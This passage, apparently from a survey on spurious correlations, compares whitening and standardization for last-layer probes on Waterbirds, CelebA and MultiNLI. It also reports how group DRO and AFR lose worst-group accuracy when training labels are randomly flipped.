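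Holstege and colleagues fitted class-balanced linear probes on the training features of ERM networks. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with unprocessed features, and by 23.6 points compared with standardization, which rescales each feature separately but leaves the correlations between them. Standardization was thus about ten points worse than no preprocessing. Preprocessing, which papers often mention only in passing, can matter more than the choice between DFR and group DRO.

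Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. It works only if the spurious feature varies more than the other features, which may not be true of negation words, the spurious feature in MultiNLI. The results were similar with two newer networks, a vision transformer pretrained with the self-supervised method DINO and the text model DeBERTa-v3-base, except that standardization did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

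Holstege and colleagues found that adding whitening to DFR helped only on Waterbirds. They had kept the background correlation in the validation set, which left just 13 waterbirds on land. Each balanced sample therefore had 52 images instead of the usual 532, so the penalty had even more influence on the choice between weightings. The smallest validation groups in CelebA and MultiNLI have 182 and 613 examples. This fits the idea that the scale of the features matters most when balanced data is scarce, although Waterbirds also differs from the other datasets in ways besides size.

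### Wrong class labels

Errors in the training labels sharply reduce group DRO's worst-group accuracy. Jo and colleagues flipped some of the training class labels at random and kept the validation labels clean. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for group DRO and for AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on poorly predicted examples.

| Dataset | Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
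|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |

Jo and colleagues blame the reliance on high losses, since a mislabelled example has a high loss only because its label is wrong. This explains the results for AFR, which weights single examples. For group DRO, which weights whole groups, the group sizes may cause much of the harm. If the groups follow the noisy labels, a flip rate of 10% puts about 350 landbirds on land into the group of waterbirds on land, which keeps only about 50 real ones. Nearly nine in ten images in the group where accuracy most needs to improve would then have the wrong label.

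Group subsampling and group upsampling would produce training data that still contain the contaminated group, so they have no obvious advantage over group DRO. DFR might do better if it retrains the last layer on clean validation data, because the label errors would then affect only its feature extractor. Jo and colleagues tested none of these three methods with flipped labels. They do list a DFR result for a set of colored digits in which 25% of the labels are wrong by design, but that version of DFR retrains the last layer on the training data. It scored 59.8%, compared with 73.1% for group DRO. It also trails group DRO on clean data, so the label errors may account for only part of the gap.
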